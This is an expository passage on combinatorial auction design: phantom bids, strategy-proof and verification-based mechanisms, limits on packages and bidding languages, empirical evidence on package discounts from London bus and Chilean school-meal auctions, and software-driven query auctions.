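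Truthful mechanisms can offer much better guarantees when bidders do not need whole bundles. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives a randomised truthful mechanism whose guarantee shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log\log m$, which barely changes as the number of goods $m$ grows. The mechanism applies to XOS values, a broad class without complementary goods, so it does not cover the airline that needs both a take-off and a landing slot.

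### Checking what bidders claim

An auctioneer can also look for lies directly. *Combinatorial Auctions without Money* (Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre, 2013) assumes that the auctioneer can catch a winner who has overstated the value of the bundle it receives. In the paper's example, a government hands out licences to sell medicines at a fixed price in various cities. A company's profit depends on its stock in those cities, which an inspector can count after the auction. A company can hide stock but cannot show stock it doesn't have. Companies can still lie about bundles they do not win. The model uses the threat of inspection instead of payments, so bidders pay nothing.

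Such an inspection does not catch phantom bids by itself. Suppose bidder 1 wants only $A$ but bids 6 for the pair under the earlier rule that multiplies each bid by the number of goods. The pair really is worth 6 to it, so the inspector finds nothing wrong, and bidder 1 gets $A$ for free. Fotakis and colleagues prove that the allocation rule must still be monotone in both the amount and the goods. For single-minded bidders, this is the same condition as in auctions with payments, so any truthful mechanism with payments has a counterpart that uses inspection instead and keeps the same guarantee. This holds for both known and unknown bidders.

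When bidders want several bundles, but none with more than two goods, a simple greedy rule with inspection guarantees a third of the highest value, even if the bundles are private. For the same bidders, truthful greedy mechanisms with payments can guarantee at most a fraction that shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Without payments, however, no deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than half of the highest value, even for known bundles. *The Power of Verification for Greedy Mechanism Design* (Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre, 2018) later showed that this form of inspection is necessary and sufficient to make any greedy rule with a fixed ranking truthful.

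These rules all depend on a value that somebody can check. An inspector can count boxes of medicine, but the value of a radio licence to a mobile operator is a forecast, and the operator's own staff may disagree about it.

### Honesty that bidders can recognise

A truthful mechanism helps only if bidders understand that honesty is best. In laboratory experiments, people bid their values more reliably when a price rises until only one bidder is left than when they submit sealed bids under the second-price rule, although the two auctions give the same result. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li formalized the difference by defining obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, in which, whenever a bidder has to act, the worst possible outcome from honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome from lying.

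Ron (2023) proves in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that, for unknown single-minded bidders, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism without randomness can beat selling all the goods as one lot at a rising price. With $m$ goods and $n$ bidders, that method guarantees $1/m$ or $1/n$ of the highest possible total value, whichever is larger. For known single-minded bidders, a mechanism by de Keijzer and colleagues (2020) achieves a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$.

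The proof uses a phantom bid. Suppose there are two goods, $A$ and $B$, and two bidders, and a mechanism guarantees more than half of the highest possible total value. Bidder 1 might value $A$ at 1, value $A$ at 5, or value only the pair, at 16. Bidder 2 has the same three possibilities, with $B$ in place of $A$. Let bidder 1 be the first bidder whose action could reveal which case it is in, and suppose it values $A$ at 5.

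- If it is honest and bidder 2 values the pair at 16, the mechanism must give both goods to bidder 2. Bidder 1 earns nothing.
- If it acts as though $A$ were worth only 1 and bidder 2 values $B$ at 1, both must win. Bidder 1 gets $A$ for at most 1 and earns at least 4.
- If it acts as though it wanted the pair and bidder 2 values $B$ at 1, bidder 1 must win both goods. It pays at most 4, because a bidder who valued the pair at 4 would also have to win, and it earns at least 1.

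The best outcome from either lie is better than the worst outcome from honesty. An obviously strategy-proof mechanism must therefore let bidder 1 act the same way in all three cases, so bidder 1's actions can never reveal which case holds. If the auctioneer knew that bidder 1 wanted only $A$, the third option would not exist and the argument would fail.

Randomness partly solves this problem. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, study auctions of identical goods in which each bidder needs a certain quantity that only it knows. Their mechanism uses the answers of a random sample of bidders to set a price per unit for the others. It guarantees only 1/400 of the highest possible total value, but it does so however many goods and bidders there are. They also prove that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism for these bidders, even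 a randomized one, can guarantee more than five sixths of that value.

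## Limits on which bundles may be bid on

An auctioneer can refuse phantom bids instead of making them unprofitable. But if the auctioneer does not know which goods the bidders want, it cannot tell bidder 1's phantom bid of 1 for the pair from bidder 3's honest bid of 1, so it must accept both or refuse both. Bosshard and Seuken note that their equilibrium results hold for any bidding language that can express every valuation, not only XOR. So a limit that removes phantom bids in all cases must also stop some honest bidders from stating their values.

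### A cap on the number of offers

Spectrum auctions typically limit each bidder to about 500 offers. This rules out the most extreme constructions, in which a bidder who wants one good needs exponentially many offers. Under the first-price rule, a cap of $k$ offers also limits how much a single-minded bidder can earn. Let $r$ be the bidder's best average profit from a single offer for $A$, the good it wants. An offer of $\beta$ for a larger bundle wins only if $\beta$ reaches the threshold for that bundle, which is never lower than the threshold for $A$. The offer therefore wins no more often than an offer of $\beta$ for $A$ would, and it adds at most $r$ to the average profit. All $k$ offers together earn at most $kr$ on average.

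A cap of one offer thus removes the whole gain, while a cap of two still allows the profit to double. In the earlier calculation against truthful rivals, one extra offer raised profit by 25 to 33 percent, so a cap of 500 does not prevent the phantom bids most likely to matter. Bosshard and Seuken point out that even the limit of $kr$ may fail under VCG-nearest, because a bidder's losing offers can lower its payment.

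A cap on the number of bids restricts honest bidders before it stops phantom bids. Under a cap of 500, an operator with a different value for every combination of nine licences cannot state them all, because that takes 511 bids, while an operator that wants one licence has 499 left for phantom bids. A cap low enough to stop phantom bids would also prevent an airline from bidding on each of two pairs of slots when it would accept either.

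### Packages fixed in advance

The auctioneer can instead publish a list of permitted packages. With two goods, there are three lists worth considering.

| Permitted packages | A bidder who wants only $A$ | A bidder who wants only the pair | Phantom offers for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ separately | can state its value | must bid on each good and may win only one | impossible |
| Only the pair | must bid on $B$ as well | can state its value | unavoidable for local bidders |
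| $A$, $B$ and the pair | can state its value | can state its value | possible |

A separate list of permitted bundles for each bidder would help only if the auctioneer already knew which goods each bidder wanted. If the auctioneer has to ask, bidder 1 can claim to want $B$.

If a Vickrey auction limits all bidders to the same list of bundles, they still do best to state their true values for the bundles on it. *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues, 2001) starts from this known result. The list does affect who gets the goods and how much the seller earns. Suppose one bidder wants only $A$ and another wants only $B$, each at a value of 1. If they may bid on single goods, both win and pay nothing. If they may bid only on the pair, one of them wins both goods and pays 1. The total value falls from 2 to 1, but the seller's revenue rises from 0 to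 1. With two such bidders for each good, allowing bids only on the pair lowers revenue too, from 2 to 1.

### Bidders who keep to a list by choice

Holzman and colleagues then ask when bidders would keep to a list that nobody enforces. Suppose every bidder states its true value for each bundle on the list and bids on nothing else. They call this a bundling equilibrium if no bidder would regret it even after learning everyone's values, in any Vickrey auction with any number of bidders. They prove that it is one exactly when the list is a quasi-field, which means that:

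- it includes the empty bundle;
- if it includes a bundle, it also includes the bundle of all the remaining goods;
- if it includes two bundles with no good in common, it also includes their union.

This is because, if the other bidders all keep to the list, the auctioneer can satisfy them with separate bundles from it. The union of those bundles is on the list, and so is the set of goods left over. Any unlisted bundle that the last bidder could have won is therefore inside a listed bundle that it can win on the same terms. Keeping to the list earns the bidder as much as stating all its true values, and under Vickrey pricing no other bid earns more.

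This can fail when the list has a gap. Suppose the goods are $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, and the list contains the empty bundle, $A$, $D$, $ABC$, $BCD$ and all four goods, but not $AD$. Bidder 1 wants $BC$, one rival wants $A$ and another wants $D$, and each bidder values its bundle at 1. If bidder 1 keeps to the list, it can bid only on bundles that overlap with a rival's, and it may win nothing. If it instead bid 1 for $BC$, it would win at a price of zero.

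The simplest lists that work divide the goods into fixed blocks and include every combination of blocks. A bidder who wants one good then bids on the whole block containing it, which is a phantom bid by the definition used here. The bidder does no better this way than by stating its values in full, so the equilibrium is weak, but it has fewer bundles to price. With 21 goods in seven blocks of three, it prices at most 127 bundles instead of about two million.

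Restricting bids can reduce efficiency. In the worst case, the auction achieves one seventh of the highest possible value with those seven blocks, and one twenty-first with a single block of all 21 goods. For $k$ blocks of equal size and $m$ goods, Holzman and colleagues prove that the auction achieves at least a fraction $\sqrt k/m$ of the highest possible value. These results depend on Vickrey pricing, because under the first-price or VCG-nearest rules a bidder can gain by shading its bids below its true values, whether for listed bundles or any others.

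### Bidding languages made for one industry

Some auctions restrict the form of the bids instead of the bundles. In a procurement auction, for instance, suppliers might name a price for each unit and a discount that depends only on how many units they win. A supplier that saves money by buying in bulk can express those savings with a few dozen numbers, but it cannot offer a special discount on one particular pair of units.

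In an auction that sells goods, the same language would have a price for each good and a bonus for quantity. With two goods, it does not prevent phantom bids. Bidder 1 can make its usual phantom bid by offering 1/2 for $A$, nothing for $B$ and a bonus of 1/2 for winning both. With a third good, it would also be offering 1/2 for $B$ and $C$ together, neither of which it wants, so the phantom bid becomes riskier. The language also restricts the airline that has a use for one particular take-off slot and one particular landing slot, because it could not offer a bonus for that pair without offering it for every other pair of slots.

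London's bus auctions use a different restriction. According to Cantillon and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Auctioning Bus Routes*, an operator can be held to all its bids on separate routes at once, so it cannot ask more for two routes together than the sum of its separate prices. The equivalent rule in an auction where bidders are buying would be that an offer for a pair of goods may not be lower than the separate offers combined. Bidder 1's phantom bid satisfies that rule, since its offer of 1 for the pair is more than the sum of its separate offers, 1/2 and 0.

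The opposite rule, forbidding any premium for the pair, would not help much either. Bidder 1 could add an offer of 1/2 for $B$ alone, which is harmless as long as nobody else bids on $A$ alone. Bidder 3, who honestly wants only the pair, would have to make separate offers that total 1 and might win only one good, which is useless without the other.

Bosshard and Seuken hope that designers can find bidding languages that make unnatural valuations hard to report while still letting bidders report honest ones, though they call this difficult. It requires some knowledge of which combinations of goods are natural in the industry, and two studies of procurement auctions have tried to infer this from bids.

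### Package discounts on London's bus routes

A supplier in a procurement auction has to perform whatever it wins, so it cannot ignore an unwanted contract the way a bidder can leave an unwanted licence idle. It can instead misstate how the units relate to one another by offering a package discount that does not reflect any cost saving, as the global bus operator did in the earlier example.

Cantillon and Pesendorfer also give an example in which an operator can run each of two routes at a cost of 5. One rival bids only on route 1 and another only on route 2. One of them always bids 7 and the other 15, but the operator does not know which. If the operator bids just under 15 on each route, it wins one route and earns almost 10. If it instead bids just under 22 for the two together, it always wins both and earns almost 12, because the rivals' bids always total 22. (The chapter gives this total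 as 23.)

To find out whether real discounts reflect savings, Cantillon and Pesendorfer collected the bids from 179 auctions of 674 routes, held between December 1995 and May 2001. They based their estimates on the 118 auctions with at most three routes. In those auctions, operators submitted 641 bids on single routes and 83 package bids below the sum of the separate prices, with an average discount of 4.5 percent. Package bids won about 30 percent of all routes.

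Nobody outside the companies sees their costs, so the method works backwards from the bids. Take a single route first. An operator with cost $c$ that bids $b$ and wins with probability $G(b)$ earns $(b-c)G(b)$ on average. If $b$ is its best bid, then

$$c=b+\frac{G(b)}{G'(b)}.$$

The slope $G'$ is negative, so the cost is below the bid. If a bid of 100 wins half the time and raising it by one unit lowers that chance by 0.05, the cost is 90. With several routes there is one such equation for every route and package, and solving them together gives the cost of each. The winning probabilities come from the distribution of all the bids in the data. Where an operator offered no real discount, the London rule may have kept it from asking more for the package, so the method gives only an upper limit on its savings.

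Cantillon and Pesendorfer found little evidence of savings. They estimate that a combination of routes costs more, on average, than the same routes run separately. They suggest this is because an operator whose garage is nearly full finds each additional bus harder to accommodate. If so, the rule against charging more for a package prevented operators from showing in their bids that combinations typically cost more. The book chapter mentions that bidders had begun to complain about the rule in auctions of six or more routes.

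The inference depends on the assumption that operators judge their chances correctly and choose the most profitable bids, in an auction whose equilibrium nobody has worked out. The data are also too few to estimate the distribution of bids without assuming its shape. Cantillon and Pesendorfer regard the effect of package bids as ambiguous in theory and do not firmly conclude that London should drop them. They propose experiments to compare London's format with separate auctions and with package auctions in which bids exclude one another.

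### Real and strategic discounts in Chilean school meals

Olivares, Weintraub and colleagues (2011) reached a more favorable verdict in *The Design of Combinatorial Auctions for Procurement*, which studied every bid in Chile's school meals auctions from 1999 to 2005. The government divides the country into about 100 territorial units and auctions a third of them each year. About 20 firms take part, and each may bid on packages of up to eight units, depending on its financial capacity. The largest firms could choose from about 19.5 million packages, but in 2004 all firms together submitted 190,000 bids.

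For each firm and auction, the analysis splits the price per meal of a package $a$ into three parts:

$$b_a=\sum_{i\in a}\delta_i\frac{v_i}{v_a}-g_{\text{scale}}(v_a)-g_{\text{density}}(a)+\varepsilon_a.$$

Here $v_i$ is the number of meals in unit $i$, $v_a$ is the number in the whole package, and $\delta_i$ is the firm's average price for the unit. The two functions $g$ are discounts for total volume and for units within about 150 kilometers of each other, and $\varepsilon_a$ is whatever remains. The comparison is between packages from the same firm in the same auction, so a firm's low prices in one region are not counted as savings from combining units there.

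The volume discount reaches about 6 percent at eight units. Three medium-sized neighboring units get a 4.5 percent discount for volume and another 1.3 percent for proximity. Discounts stop growing after about seven units. These discounts are large for an industry with typical margins of 4 to 8 percent.

Olivares and colleagues then tested how much of this discounting was strategic. As the London example suggests, a strategic discount is most profitable when rivals' prices for a unit vary a lot and do not move together with their prices for the rest of the package, because the package total is then easier to predict than its parts. The researchers measured how the discount changed with these two features in packages of units far apart, where proximity cannot save money. The table shows how much larger the discount became, as a percentage of the average discount, when each feature shifted by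 two standard deviations in the direction that favors strategic discounting.

| Packages | Rivals' prices vary more | Rivals' prices move together less |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, all firms | less than 3.5% | less than 4.5% |
| Two units, firms already operating near both | 14.7% | 10% |
| Four units | 2.7% | 1.0% |

Both effects have the predicted sign but are small. Olivares and colleagues conclude that firms do discount strategically, but that most of the discount reflects real savings. However, their test detects only the strategic discounting that varies with these two features. If firms discounted all their packages by the same amount for strategic reasons, the researchers would have counted that discount as a saving.

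Some packages still looked suspicious. Firms gave larger discounts for combining a unit in Santiago with one in the extreme south, more than 2,000 kilometers away, than for combining two units in Santiago. In 2000 a medium-sized firm won a southern unit in a package with three units from a region over 1,200 kilometers away. When the researchers removed the southern unit and solved the allocation again with the remaining bids, the firm won nothing. This suggests that the firm bid strategically but does not prove it, since it might have bid lower on the other three units if it had known the southern one was not for sale.

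The resulting advice is to keep package bids in general but to try auctioning the far north and far south separately. Olivares and colleagues say they do not know how much the suspicious packages cost the government. Separate auctions would also prevent firms from passing on any savings from buying in bulk for both regions. Still, the Chilean auctioneer can check the distance between regions, and few other auctioneers have so visible a sign that two items do not belong together.

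The limit on package size seems to have raised costs only slightly, since the savings from combining units stop growing at about seven units. Recalculating the outcome with the same bids but no limits on how much one firm may win lowered the total cost by only 0.3 percent. However, firms had never been allowed to bid on larger packages, so the calculation cannot show what they would have offered for them.

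The later *Measuring the Performance of Large-Scale Combinatorial Auctions* (Kim, Olivares and Weintraub, 2014) estimated the Chilean firms' costs from their bids, as Cantillon and Pesendorfer had done in London. By its estimates, combining units saved about 5 percent, the firms' margins were also about 5 percent, and the allocation was about 98 percent efficient. Together with the London results, this suggests that package bids need to be justified separately for each industry.

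### Software that chooses the questions

Honest bidders also struggle to pick the right bundles from a long list, so some recent designs use software to choose them. A machine-learning model estimates each bidder's values from its answers so far, and the auctioneer asks the bidder to price the bundle it is predicted to win. In another version, the software sets prices for the goods and each bidder names the bundle it would buy.

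This makes a phantom bid harder to place, because bidder 1 cannot offer 1 for the pair unless the software asks about it. But the software chooses its questions based on earlier answers. A bidder that feigns some interest in $B$ makes questions about $B$ more likely, and can then answer them with any price. An honest bidder may meanwhile never be asked about a bundle it values highly. Letting bidders volunteer offers would solve that problem, but it would also make phantom bids easy to place again.

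Vickrey pricing protects less well against misreporting here than in a sealed auction, because one bidder's answers influence which questions the others get. In the example with bids of 7, 6 and 10, bidder 1 should pay 4 for $A$. If the software never asked bidder 3 about the pair, bidder 1 would pay nothing, so bidder 1 has a reason to steer the questions. A designer can weaken this incentive by choosing the questions that determine bidder 1's price as if bidder 1 were absent. Simulations of such auctions commonly assume that bidders answer truthfully, so their efficiency figures leave out any loss from false answers.
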